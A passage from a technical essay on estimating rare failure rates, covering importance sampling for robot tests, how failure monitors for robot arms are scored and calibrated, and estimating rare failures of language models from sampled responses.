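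p̂ = (1/n) Σ Wᵢ Fᵢ

where Fᵢ is 1 if episode i fails and 0 otherwise. The robot's physics and the policy's choices don't appear in W. Given the same state and obstacle, they have the same probabilities under both distributions, so they cancel.

### Weights that multiply over time

Small differences between the two distributions add up over a long episode. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, describe this in a survey of methods that reweight whole sequences. If the step weights are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means. The same holds for their squares:

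E[W²] = E[w₁²] × E[w₂²] × … × E[w_T²]

The second moment, E[w²], measures how unequal the weights are. Weights average 1 under a proposal that covers everything, so a second moment of 1.05 at one step means a variance of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.22. That spread is small, but over 100 steps the second moment grows to 1.05^100, or about 131.

Suppose each step weight is either 0.78 or 1.22, with equal probability. An episode with 50 of each has a weight of about 0.08. Most episodes have weights well below 1, and a few with very large weights bring the average up to 1.

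The effective sample size shows how much information remains. It is the number of equally weighted episodes that would give an average about as precise:

n_eff = (ΣWᵢ)² / ΣWᵢ²

n_eff is n when all the weights are equal and close to 1 when one weight is far larger than the rest. In a large sample, n_eff is about n divided by the second moment.

| Steps per episode | Second moment of W | Effective size of 10,000 episodes |
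|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 9,500 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 3,800 |
| 40 | 7.0 | 1,400 |
| 100 | 131 | 76 |
| 200 | 17,000 | less than 1 |

*TeamTR* (2026), a paper on training teams of language models, measured the same effect when reusing old rollouts from a team of three. The effective sample size was 42% of the actual sample size with one model updated and 18% with two, and the largest weight rose from 87 to 312.

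A defensive mixture takes a share ε of its draws from the ordinary distribution, which caps the weight of a single draw at 1/ε. For the Go2, ε is 0.01, so a step weight can't exceed 100. But the limit on a product of 40 such weights is 100^40, which is too high to be useful.

He and colleagues also track the running product of the step weights. In their robot-arm tasks, the sampler switches to ordinary draws for the rest of the episode once the product falls below 0.01. Each later step then has a weight of 1, so the product stops changing. This keeps failures from having negligible weights, but it doesn't limit large weights.

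A tester can cap the weight of the whole episode by applying the mixture once per episode instead of once per step. With probability ε, every draw in the episode is ordinary. Otherwise, every draw comes from the guided proposal. If R is the product of ratios under the guided proposal, the weight under the mixture is

W = 1 / ((1 − ε)/R + ε)

With ε at 0.1, a product of 10,000 becomes a weight of just under 10, and a product of 0.01 becomes 0.011. The cap holds for episodes of any length and hardly changes the small weights, which a good proposal gives to most failures.

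### What the Go2 test saved

The first version of the paper says importance sampling reduces the number of rollouts by orders of magnitude. The revised version gives no measured factor and says the reduction must be assessed from the weights in the actual sample. The paper plots bootstrap intervals for the Go2 but doesn't list them in its tables.

Other published figures allow a rough estimate. For a failure probability, the relevant effective sample size, k_eff, is computed from failed episodes only. The relative error of the estimated probability is about 1/√k_eff, just as it is 1/√k for k failures in plain Monte Carlo.

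The baseline estimate comes from 119,990 guided rollouts. The same number of random rollouts would contain about 43 failures, giving a relative error of 15%. Matching the guided estimate's relative error would therefore take k_eff/43 times as many random rollouts.

He and colleagues compared the baseline with an improved policy on the same 120,000 guided episodes. The improved policy succeeded in 681 episodes where the baseline failed, so the baseline failed at least 681 times. If it failed exactly that often and all failures had equal weights, the relative error would be 3.8% and the saving about 16-fold. Unequal weights reduce the saving, which disappears if k_eff is only 43. Episodes where both policies failed would increase the saving, but they don't report how many there were.

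A second clue comes from a control experiment in which they retrained the policy for three rounds on randomly collected data. The estimated failure rates were 0.0357%, 0.0399% and 0.0389%, compared with 0.0358% for the baseline. If the true rate never changed and the tests were independent, this spread implies a relative error of about 6% and about a sevenfold saving. But with only four values, the results are compatible with anything from no saving to about a 20-fold saving.

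The comparison also shows that raw counts from a guided test can be misleading. The improved policy failed in 335 episodes in which the baseline succeeded, and it had 346 fewer failures overall, a reduction of at most 51%. But the weighted failure rate fell by 59%, from 0.0358% to 0.0147%.

In another experiment, He and colleagues had a real robot arm put a banana on a plate. They ran 50 trials, but the weights gave an effective sample size of only 12.44. One policy had an estimated failure rate of 6.05%, with a 95% interval of 1.8% to 11.9%.

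### Learning a proposal that depends on the state

A long product of weights isn't necessarily a problem. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) derives the best proposal for choosing disturbances step by step. V(s) is the probability that an episode in state s will end in failure under ordinary disturbances. If each disturbance fully determines the next state, s′, the best proposal multiplies the disturbance's ordinary probability by V(s′)/V(s), so disturbances that raise the risk become more likely.

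The weight of a step is the inverse, V(s)/V(s′). In the product over an episode, each V except the first and the last appears once above and once below the line, so they cancel:

W = V(s₀)/V(s₁) × V(s₁)/V(s₂) × … × V(s_{T−1})/V(s_T) = V(s₀)/V(s_T)

For a failed episode, V(s_T) is 1, so the weight is V(s₀), however long the episode was. For example, if the risk rises from 0.002% to 0.1%, then to 10% and then to 100%, the step weights are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.1. Their product is 0.00002, which equals the initial risk of 0.002%. With a fixed starting state, every failure has the same weight, and the estimate has no variance.

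V is hard to learn. The Go2 model estimates something slightly different from V, because its positive labels cover only the last four steps before a fall. A bump that unsettles the robot ten steps before it falls is therefore labeled safe in training.

Corso and colleagues tested their method on a controller that balances a pendulum for 20 steps while random torques disturb it. In the version with continuous torques, the controller fails in about 0.002% of episodes. Each estimate used 50,000 rollouts, a number that would produce about one failure on average with plain Monte Carlo. To get enough examples early on, the method first counts the riskiest fraction of episodes as failures, then tightens the definition until only real failures count.

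The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right. The table shows the average relative error over ten repetitions and its standard deviation. Negative numbers mean the estimate was too low.

| | One proposal | Two proposals | Four proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal that ignores the state | −52% ± 5% | −25% ± 21% | −5% ± 48% |
| Proposal that depends on the state | −51% ± 2% | −4% ± 12% | +2% ± 27% |
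| Plain Monte Carlo | +43% ± 120% | | |

With one proposal, the method usually learned to make the pendulum fall to one side and missed falls to the other, so it very consistently found about half of the failure probability. When the method used two proposals, each proposal specialized in one side.

When there are several proposals, Corso and colleagues weight each episode by its ordinary probability divided by the average of its probabilities under all the proposals. If the proposal for left falls produces a fall to the right, that episode has a tiny probability under that proposal, so dividing by that probability alone would give a huge weight. The average also includes the episode's higher probability under the proposal for right falls, which keeps the weight small.

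The reference failure rate is an estimate from 5 million random rollouts. These contain only about 98 failures, so the estimate has a relative error of 10%, which makes it hard to tell whether errors of a few percent are meaningful. Corso and colleagues also note that in early trials, the method failed when each disturbance consisted of many numbers.

### A bound instead of an estimate

A regulator may want an upper bound on p that holds with high confidence. The Clopper-Pearson interval can't provide one here because weighted outcomes can take values other than 0 and 1. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that works for weighted outcomes in tests that vary only the starting condition.

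The method first trains a surrogate, a fast model that predicts which starts fail. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, so it gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every untested start. The method runs the simulator mostly on uncertain starts near the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe, plus some chosen at random. It then encloses the predicted failures in a simple shape and draws a share α of the test episodes from inside it. The rest come from the ordinary distribution, so no importance weight can exceed 1/(1 − α).

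With probability at least 1 − β,

p ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1)(1 − α))

where V is now the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. The square root shrinks if the surrogate finds most failures and their weights are similar. The last term doesn't depend on the observed failures. It allows for large weights that the sample happens not to contain.

Dietrich and colleagues used a simulated quadrotor that must stay within a range of heights. With a million episodes, α at 0.15 and β at one in a million, their bound on the failure probability was 1.38%. The binomial bound from plain Monte Carlo was 1.43%, and the true probability was about 1.37%. By the formula, even a perfect surrogate would give about 1.39% on average, so chance may have made the published bound slightly tighter. The surrogate missed some failures, but the bound remains valid because 85% of the episodes are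 ordinary.

In a cruise-control example with a failure probability of 0.845%, the gap between the bound and the true value shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for plain Monte Carlo. The faster rate can't continue indefinitely, because V stays above zero as long as some episodes are ordinary, and the square-root term eventually becomes the larger one.

Neither system fails as rarely as the Go2, and the last term matters more when p is small. At 95% confidence and α = 0.15, that term is about 10/n, so if no failures turn up, the bound is more than three times the 3/n from the rule of three.

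Suppose each Go2 episode needed only one draw and the surrogate were perfect. With 120,000 episodes, the 95% upper bound would be about 0.045%, compared with 0.046% for plain Monte Carlo with 43 failures. So at this failure rate and sample size, importance sampling could improve the estimate considerably but would hardly lower the upper bound.

### Scoring a failure predictor on guided rollouts

Guided rollouts contain far more failures than random ones, which makes them attractive for testing a failure predictor. The precision and recall measured on them don't apply to ordinary use, but the importance weights can correct both if each episode adds its weight, instead of 1, to its cell of the confusion matrix.

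Suppose 1% of the ground is rough and 99% is smooth, and a tester draws 500 episodes from each. An episode on rough ground has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and one on smooth ground has a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. On rough ground, 100 episodes fail, and the predictor flags 90 of them along with 80 safe ones. On smooth ground, one episode fails, and the predictor misses it and flags five safe ones.

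| | Raw | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe and flagged | 90 | 90 × 0.02 = 1.8 |
| Unsafe, not flagged | 11 | 10 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98 = 2.18 |
| Safe but flagged | 85 | 80 × 0.02 + 5 × 1.98 = 11.5 |
| Safe, not flagged | 814 | 320 × 0.02 + 494 × 1.98 = 984.5 |
| Failure share | 10.1% | 0.40% |
| Precision | 51% | 14% |
| Recall | 89% | 45% |
| F1, unsafe class | 0.65 | 0.21 |

The precision formula for a changed failure share wouldn't work here, because it assumes that the safe and unsafe guided episodes are typical of those in ordinary use. Rough ground accounts for 44% of the safe guided episodes but less than 1% of safe episodes in ordinary use. With the raw recall of 89% and the raw false-positive rate of 9.5%, the formula would give a precision of 3.6%.

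The weighted scores are correct on average in large samples, but here they are very uncertain because the single failure on smooth ground has 99 times the weight of a failure on rough ground. The 101 failures have an effective sample size of 4, and a bootstrap interval for recall would run from about 23% to 94%.

If the true failure rate on smooth ground is 1 in 500, a sample like this has a 37% chance of containing no such failures. Recall would then appear to be 90% and the failure share 0.2%. The effective number of failures would be 100, so both figures would look precise.

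This is a particular risk if the predictor also guides the sampling. The Go2's criticality model selects the test obstacles and also acts as the risk monitor that triggers the switch to the improved policy. If the model rates a failure as unlikely, the sampler rarely draws it and the monitor would miss it. The model's recall should therefore be measured on random rollouts or on rollouts guided by a different model.

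### When the sampler never draws a failure region

The pendulum experiment shows that repeating a test isn't enough to detect a missed region. With one proposal, ten runs gave estimates within a few percentage points of each other, but all were about half the true value. Repetition helps only if the runs' errors can differ, for example by starting the runs from different proposals.

Chen and colleagues point out that if the proposal gives a region zero probability, the data determine only a range for the answer. For example, if the missing region has an ordinary probability of 0.1%, the simplest range for the failure probability p runs from the covered part's contribution to that contribution plus 0.1%.

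In *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, Renganathan and Booth (2026) mix the ordinary distribution into every proposal for this reason. They prove that their method eventually explores all possible inputs, and criticize an earlier method that can miss isolated failure regions. But they aim to use only hundreds of simulator runs. If a tenth of the draws are ordinary, a region with a probability of 0.01% takes about 300,000 draws to find with 95% confidence, unless the surrogate points to it. Corso and colleagues found that adding ordinary draws didn't improve their estimates, probably because those draws never produced a failure.

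Averaging the weights of all episodes, including safe ones, is a quick way to check whether the proposal covers everything. If it does, the average should be close to 1. An average of 0.6 means that the sample represents only about 60% of ordinary episodes, and the rest may contain failures. An average near 1 is weaker evidence of full coverage, because leaving out a region with a probability of 0.1% would lower the average by only 0.001.

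A more targeted check is to take known failures from training logs, searches or earlier random tests and calculate the weight each would have under the proposal. A weight far above 1 means that the proposal draws that failure far less often than random testing would. This can reveal a gap in the proposal before the guided test begins, but only for types of failure already found.

For the Go2, plain Monte Carlo is still a practical check on the guided estimate. He and colleagues already ran about 120,000 guided episodes for each version of the policy. If the 0.036% estimate is right, the same number of random episodes would give about 43 failures and a 95% interval of roughly 0.026% to 0.048%. If the guided sampler had missed half of the failure probability, as the single-proposal pendulum test did, there would be about 86 failures.

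## Robot manipulation monitors tested on few failures

Researchers can run a simulated robot dog 120,000 times, but they usually run a real robot arm only a few dozen times. Monitors for real arms are therefore tested on very few failures, even though the arms fail often. In the tests below, between a third and about 70% of the runs were unsafe, which here usually means that the robot didn't complete its task. Precision and F1 are much higher at these failure rates than they would be for a policy that rarely fails.

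### A baseline that flags every run

In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for a robot arm that carries objects on a flat tray without gripping them. The arm moves at full speed, and a run is unsafe if the object falls off. They recorded 5,775 simulated runs and 254 real ones, and used about a tenth of each set for testing.

Shangguan and colleagues used FAIL-Detect as their baseline, a monitor from *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) that learns only from successful runs. In simulation, all ten versions of it had a recall of 1.000, and each version's precision equalled its accuracy, at 0.389 or slightly less. This means the baseline flagged every run, so its precision and accuracy were both just the share of runs that failed. Some versions scored as low as 0.369 because Shangguan and colleagues count a late alarm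 as a false positive.

A monitor that flags every rollout has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the failure share π, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). That is 0.56 at a failure share of 38.9%, 0.11 at 5.9% (the share in SMARLA's driving test), and 0.002 at 0.1%. An F1 of 0.56 is therefore no better than flagging every rollout at the first failure share, but much better at the other two.

The best version of the new monitor had precision and recall of 0.995 and an accuracy of 0.997. On about 577 test runs, that is one missed failure and one false positive. If the false positive was an alarm on a safe run, the false-positive rate is about 0.3%, with a 95% upper limit of 1.6%. For a robot that drops its load once in 100 runs, precision would fall to about 78%, or to 39% if the false-positive rate were at its upper limit.

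The new monitor trained on labelled failures, probably about 1,800 of them, while FAIL-Detect trained on none, so any difference in their results could come from the training data as well as the design.

### Alarms that come too late

An alarm is useful only if it comes while the robot can still prevent the failure. For every unsafe run, Shangguan and colleagues found the last moment at which an emergency stop would have kept the object on the tray. They replayed the run, stopped the arm halfway to the failure, and checked whether the object still fell. If it did, they tried an earlier stop; if not, they tried a later one, halving the interval each time. A run that fails after 100 steps needs about seven replays. On the real robot, someone has to put everything back in place before each replay, which helps explain why there are only 254 of these runs.

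Counting late alarms as false positives keeps them from lowering recall, because a late alarm then counts as neither a caught failure nor a missed one. One version of the monitor, which learned only to judge whether the deadline had passed, had a recall of 1.000, a precision of 0.574 and an accuracy of 0.850. This works out to about 117 failures flagged in time and 87 false positives. The test set has more than 200 failures and none counts as missed, so nearly all of the 87 must be late alarms. If late alarms counted as misses, recall would be little more than half.

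The same version had the best timeliness score, 0.990, compared with 0.923 for the complete monitor. Timeliness is the time of the alarm divided by the time of the deadline, averaged over the failures caught in time. Later alarms score higher so that the robot doesn't slow down needlessly, but a monitor that waits until 99% of the available time has passed will often miss the deadline.

False alarms do little harm here, because the arm can slow down instead of stopping. In one real run, the object would have fallen 0.86 seconds into a planned 1.2-second motion. The arm slowed down as the predicted risk rose and finished safely in 1.3 seconds. Moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds.

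In the real-robot tests, each fold had 27 runs, about 14 of them unsafe. Averaged over ten folds, the best version had a precision of 94.4% and a recall of 98.5%. With 14 unsafe runs, missing one lowers recall from 100% to 93%, and even perfect recall has a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 100%. Combining the ten folds adds less evidence than their 270 test runs suggest, because only 254 runs were recorded and some must therefore appear in more than one fold.

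### One test suite, two failure shares

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on the same set of simulated tasks for two policies, π0 and OpenVLA, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each monitor is a small network that reads the policy's internal activations at each step and outputs a risk score. An earlier version, SAFE, learned from rollouts in ordinary conditions. SAFECAST also learns from rollouts with distracting objects on the table or reworded instructions.

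| | π0 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Test rollouts | 2,406 | 2,406 |
| Failure share | 35.7% | 71.1% |
| F1 of flagging everything | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| F1 of SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| F1 of SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| SAFECAST's F1 at its best alarm setting | 0.94 | 0.94 |

SAFECAST has a higher F1 on OpenVLA than on π0, but it beats flagging every rollout by only 0.04 on OpenVLA, compared with 0.22 on π0. A monitor with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% on both policies would have a precision of 82% and an F1 of 0.81 on π0's rollouts, and a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.87 on OpenVLA's. The difference in failure share could therefore explain about half of the gap between SAFECAST's two F1 scores.

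The rest may come from averaging, because the F1 scores for SAFE and SAFECAST are averages over nine alarm settings, from ones that rarely raise an alarm to ones that often do, and a tester would never use most of them. At its best setting, SAFECAST has almost the same F1 on both policies, but that comparison is also flawed because the best setting was chosen using the test results.

On a real robot, SAFECAST's average F1 with π0 was 0.54, while flagging every run would score 0.73. None of the 15 settings that Rajaprakash and colleagues list for this case gave an F1 above 0.67. With π0-FAST, a variant of the policy, SAFECAST scored slightly higher than flagging every run, at 0.81 against 0.77. An operator would still prefer SAFECAST in both cases, because a monitor that stops every run makes the robot useless. F1 is a poor guide when more than half of the runs fail, because indiscriminate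 alarms then score too highly.

Their areas under the ROC curve cover only the part of the curve that the alarm settings reach, so the usual 0.5 for random guessing isn't the right benchmark. A monitor that flags everything, for example, gets an area of zero. SAFECAST's score of 0.45 on π0 in simulation therefore doesn't necessarily mean it did worse than random guessing.

The training data contained few failures. For π0 in simulation, SAFE was trained on 436 successes and 16 failures. The altered rollouts added 72 successes and 15 failures, nearly doubling the number of failures. Some of SAFECAST's advantage may therefore come from having more failures of any kind. To separate this effect from that of the altered conditions, a tester could train a third monitor on 31 failures from ordinary conditions.

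Rajaprakash and colleagues also tried different lighting, coloured tabletops, and instructions in the passive voice. Training and calibrating on all of these together generally gave worse results than using only distracting objects and simple paraphrases.

### What balanced accuracy hides

Balanced accuracy is a popular alternative because a monitor that flags every rollout, or none, scores 0.5 whatever the failure rate. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses it for this reason to evaluate the monitor FIPER on five tasks with different failure rates.

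False alarms again lower the score too little. A monitor with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate scores 0.925, but if 1% of runs fail, only about 15% of its alarms are correct.

FIPER combines two scores. The first uses a network trained, only on observations from successful runs, to reproduce the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. The score is the difference between the two networks' outputs, which is larger on unfamiliar observations. The second score measures how widely many action sequences sampled from the policy scatter. It is low when the samples form tight clusters, such as two clusters for a robot that could pass an obstacle on either side, and high when they spread out without a clear pattern. FIPER raises an alarm only if each score, summed over the last few steps, is above its threshold.

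Two ways of setting those thresholds gave the same average balanced accuracy across the five tasks. The last column is calculated from each method's error rates, assuming a robot that fails once in 100 runs.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy | Precision at a 1% failure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set for the run as a whole | 72% | 16% | 0.78 | 4.3% |
| Set for each step separately | 91% | 35% | 0.78 | 2.6% |

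The second threshold catches 19 more of every 100 failures and falsely flags 19 more of every 100 successes, so both thresholds have the same balanced accuracy. At a failure share of 1%, there are 99 successes for every failure, so each additional failure caught brings 99 additional false alarms. Balanced accuracy therefore weights a missed failure 99 times as heavily as a false alarm. At a failure share of 50%, it weights them equally. For an operator, the harm of a missed failure relative to a false alarm doesn't change with the failure share in this way.

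Xu and colleagues also report balanced accuracy for FAIL-Detect, along with a "weighted accuracy" that gives recall even more weight when failures are rare. It weights recall by the share of successful runs, and the fraction of successes left unflagged by the share of failures, which reverses the weights in ordinary accuracy. If 1% of runs fail, recall gets 99% of the weight, so a monitor that flags every run scores 0.99.

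### How much data is behind the scores

The table compares the test data. Some failure shares are calculated from published success rates, and SAFECAST's simulated tests are in the earlier table.

| Monitor and test | Test rollouts | Failure share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREFAIL, simulation | about 577 | about 39% | precision 0.995, recall 0.995 |
| PREFAIL, real robot | 27 per fold | about 50% | precision 0.94, recall 0.985 |
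| FIPER, sorting blocks, simulation | 400 | 35% | balanced accuracy 0.66 |
| FIPER, stacking blocks, simulation | 800 | 58% | balanced accuracy 0.73 |
| FIPER, pushing a T-shaped object, simulation | 300 | 66% | balanced accuracy 0.71 |
| FIPER, folding a rope, real robot | 20 | 50% | balanced accuracy 0.85 |
| FIPER, pushing a chair, real robot | 20 | about 33% | balanced accuracy 0.96 |
| FAIL-Detect, simulation | 2,000 | varies by task | balanced accuracy about 0.76 |
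| FAIL-Detect, real robot | 50 | varies by task | balanced accuracy about 0.74 |

FIPER's two best scores come from its two smallest tests. The rope test has ten failures and the chair test has about seven. Catching seven out of seven failures gives a 95% confidence interval for recall of 59% to 100%.

Balanced accuracy is the average of two proportions from separate groups of runs, so its standard error is

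½√(r(1 − r)/m + f(1 − f)/n)

where r is the recall on m unsafe runs and f is the false-positive rate on n safe ones. For the rope test, with ten runs in each group and 85% of each classified correctly, it is 8 percentage points. Römer and colleagues give the result as 0.85 ± 0.00. Their figure is the standard deviation over five random seeds, so it covers variation between repetitions of the method but leaves out the much larger uncertainty from having only 20 test runs. For FAIL-Detect's real-robot tests, an even split of 50 runs would give a standard error of about 6 points, which is larger than many differences between monitors.

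If only 1% of 2,000 runs were unsafe, the 20 failures would contribute nearly all of the standard error.

The scores are also somewhat optimistic. FAIL-Detect's 0.76 and 0.74 are averages of the best version's score in each test, and the best version varied between tests. Römer and colleagues chose the threshold type and the number of steps to sum based on their results on the same five tasks.

The tests leave out policies that rarely fail. Xu and colleagues dropped a simulated lifting task because both of their policies succeeded every time. In FIPER's sorting task, the robot failed in only 11% of ordinary runs, so Römer and colleagues changed the size of the blocks and the position of the boxes to provoke more failures. About 129 of the 140 failures in that test occurred under these altered conditions. The resulting recall therefore mostly describes failures caused by unfamiliar block sizes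 and box positions, and it may be quite different for failures in ordinary runs.

### Setting a threshold from successes alone

Training a monitor on successful runs is attractive because collecting the data doesn't require causing failures. The monitor measures how unusual the current situation is compared with those runs. FAIL-Detect's best score, for example, comes from a network trained to turn observations from successful demonstrations into random noise. The network turns unfamiliar observations into noise with unusually large values.

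The remaining problem is to decide how unusual is too unusual. FAIL-Detect, FIPER and SAFECAST all use conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from the ranks of past scores. The simplest version works like this:

1. Run the policy until there are n new successful runs that played no part in training the score.
2. Record the highest score that each run reached.
3. Choose δ, the acceptable chance of a false alarm in a successful run.
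4. Sort the n highest scores from low to high, and take number k as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up.
5. In operation, raise an alarm as soon as the score goes above the threshold.

With 50 successful runs and δ at 10%, (n + 1)(1 − δ) is 45.9, so the threshold is the 46th score.

This works because, if the next successful run and the other n all come from the same distribution, the next run is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1. It causes a false alarm only if its highest score is above the k-th lowest of the others, which is true for n + 1 − k of the n + 1 possible ranks. In the example, that is 5/51, or 9.8%. The argument doesn't depend on what the score measures or how its values are distributed.

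A single threshold for the whole run can be too high for the easier parts, because scores naturally rise during difficult movements. FAIL-Detect and one version of FIPER therefore let the threshold vary over time. They use some of the successful runs to calculate an average score curve, then measure how far each remaining run's score rises above it. This gives one number per run, so the same argument about ranks applies, but n is now the number of remaining runs.

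FIPER's main results use a threshold that doesn't have this guarantee. It limits false alarms at each step separately, so they accumulate over a run, as they did for SMARLA's driving monitor. This is why FIPER's false-positive rate in the table is 35% instead of 16%.

### The limits of the guarantee

With n successful runs, the lowest false-alarm rate the method can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), because even if the threshold is set at the highest score among them, the next successful run has a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding it. The limit is 9.1% with 10 runs and 2.0% with 50. Guaranteeing 1% takes 99 successful runs. SMARLA's driving monitor would need a rate of 0.07% if 0.1% of runs failed, and guaranteeing that takes about 1,400.

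Römer and colleagues average their results over ten values of δ, from 1% to 10%. With only ten calibration runs for each real task, the guarantee can hold for only one of these values, 10%. In SAFECAST's real-robot test of π0, the ordinary calibration data contain 14 successes, so the guarantee can hold only when δ is at least 6.7%.

The guaranteed false-alarm rate is also an average over all the calibration sets the tester could have collected. If the threshold is the highest score from ten runs, one calibration set in 20 gives an actual false-alarm rate above 26%. The exact bound gives the same 26% for a policy with no failures in ten trials, because in both cases the only evidence is ten runs without an event.

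The guarantee also requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs. Averaged over the ten settings, FIPER's whole-run threshold should have produced false alarms in at most 5.5% of successful runs, but it produced them in 16%. Most of the successful test runs took place in altered conditions, which probably explains much of the difference.

Xu and colleagues calibrated FAIL-Detect on ordinary towel-folding and cleaning runs on a real robot, then crumpled the towel or replaced it with a green one. Most of the scores they tried then produced many more false alarms, and some flagged nearly every success. Calibrating on successful runs in the new conditions helped, but an operator can't do that for unforeseen conditions. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of the flagged successes were slow or jerky enough to count as failures.

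This makes the baseline result in *PREFAIL* puzzling. Shangguan and colleagues split their simulated runs at random, so successful runs in the calibration and test data should be alike. A properly calibrated threshold would then flag about δ of the successful test runs, however bad the score was, but FAIL-Detect flagged all of them. Unless δ was close to 1, the comparison must have broken one of the method's assumptions, for example by calibrating on a different kind of run. I wouldn't take this result as evidence that learning from successes can't work for fast movements.

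### Guarantees for recall need failures

Conformal calibration on successes does not guarantee any level of recall. A monitor that raised an alarm in a random 5% of runs would meet a 5% limit on false alarms but catch only 5% of failures. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing failure detection would require failure data.

The same reasoning about ranks shows how many unsafe runs a tester needs. Suppose the tester has m unsafe runs, takes the highest score from each, and sets the threshold just below the lowest of these. The next unsafe run then has at most a 1 in m + 1 chance of staying under the threshold and being missed. To guarantee that this chance is no more than 5%, the tester needs 19 unsafe runs, which is more than FIPER's two real-robot tests contain together. If a policy fails once in 1,000 runs, collecting 19 failures would take about 19,000 runs.

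But there is only one threshold, and the two guarantees may require different values. If some failures never look more unusual than an ordinary success, a threshold low enough to catch them will also flag many successful runs. More data would make both rates more certain, but only a better score can remove the overlap between failures and successes.

In 2022, Farid, Snyder and colleagues derived class-conditional bounds, which separately limit the false-alarm rate among successes and the miss rate among failures. They trained failure predictors for a drone and a robot arm by minimizing such bounds. Their method uses labelled failures and can bound the miss rate tightly only if it has enough of them.

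Provoking failures doesn't solve the problem, because the ranks are equally likely only if the calibration failures come from the same distribution as the failures in use. Calibrating on nineteen failures with oversized blocks would give a guarantee for oversized blocks, but not for the 11% of ordinary sorting runs that fail for other reasons.

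## Rare failures of language models

Testers of a language model may well need a million rollouts. A server can produce that many, whereas every rollout on a real robot arm takes physical time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A failure that occurs once in a million responses would not appear in most evaluations, but would occur at least a thousand times a day in use.

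A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities. A rollout here is a prompt drawn from a stated distribution, followed by a response sampled from the model. If the model works as an agent, the rollout also includes its tool calls, such as commands and web requests, and continues until the task ends.

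### Two sources of chance

Let e(x) be the probability that a response to prompt x is unsafe, which Jones and colleagues call the prompt's elicitation probability. The failure probability p is the average of e(x) over the stated distribution of prompts. An estimate of p therefore has two sources of error, the choice of prompts and the sampling of responses. Responses to the same prompt are correlated, like episodes that share a starting condition, so sampling more responses per prompt reduces only the second source of error.

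Suppose one prompt in 1,000 makes the model fail half the time and no other prompt ever does, so p is 0.05%. A tester samples 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. There is a 37% chance that none of those prompts is dangerous, in which case all 100,000 responses are safe. Applying the rule of three to the responses would then give an upper bound of 0.003%, but the true rate is about 17 times higher. Applying it to the 1,000 prompts would give a valid bound of 0.3%. Sampling one response to each of 100,000 prompts would take the same number of responses and produce about 50 failures on average.

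To get a standard error that accounts for this grouping, the tester can compute the unsafe fraction for each prompt and divide the standard deviation of those fractions by the square root of the number of prompts. If many prompts are paraphrases of the same question, the calculation uses questions as the groups instead of prompts.

Repeated responses are still useful for learning how failures are distributed. A model that fails in 0.1% of responses to every prompt has the same p, 0.1%, as one that always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the others. After a failure, asking the first model again nearly always gives a safe response, but asking the second again never does. Distinguishing the two models requires repeated responses to the same prompt.

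*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), an early paper on this problem, studied small models that always chose the most probable token, so only the input was random. It compared importance sampling over inputs with extrapolation from a distribution fitted to the model's token scores. Both methods did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

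### Failures concentrated in a few maths problems

A reliability of 99.999%, or "five nines", means one failure in 100,000. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure failure rates this low on school maths, which current models nearly always get right. They wrote nine question templates in which the names and numbers vary, each with roughly 100,000 equally likely versions. One template asks how many fruits a farmer can harvest in a year, given the size of the field, the number of fruits per unit of area and the number of months between harvests.

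The experiments tested three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For each problem, the model gave between 4 and 24 answers, and the most common one was taken as its final answer. A wrong or tied vote counted as a failure. The measured failure rates therefore apply to the voted answer, not to single answers, and depend on the number of votes. On one template, Qwen's failure rate fell from 0.15% with 4 votes to 0.06% with 16.

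The failures were very unevenly spread. On a template about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the water's part of the ratio was 1, although only one version in 15 has that value. On a template about coloured balls, 82% of gpt-oss's failures involved the fraction 2/7, one of 31 possible fractions.

Gemini's failures on the harvest template were even more concentrated. The published concentration scores imply that, with 16 votes, about 99% of the failures involved a field size of 35 and about 99% involved a density of 43. So nearly all came from the 150 versions of the template, out of 81,000, that require multiplying 35 by 43. Gemini failed on about half of those 150.

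### The cross-entropy method

Kim and colleagues used this concentration to build a proposal for importance sampling. Their cross-entropy method learns how often to draw each value of each variable:

1. Start with all values equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of problems from the current proposal, run the model and keep the problems on which it failed.
3. Give each failure its importance weight.
4. For every value of every variable, compute its share of the total weight.
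5. Move the proposal a tenth of the way towards those shares. If the batch had no failures, leave it unchanged.
6. After ten rounds, mix in the ordinary distribution as a safeguard, draw the final sample and compute the weighted failure rate.

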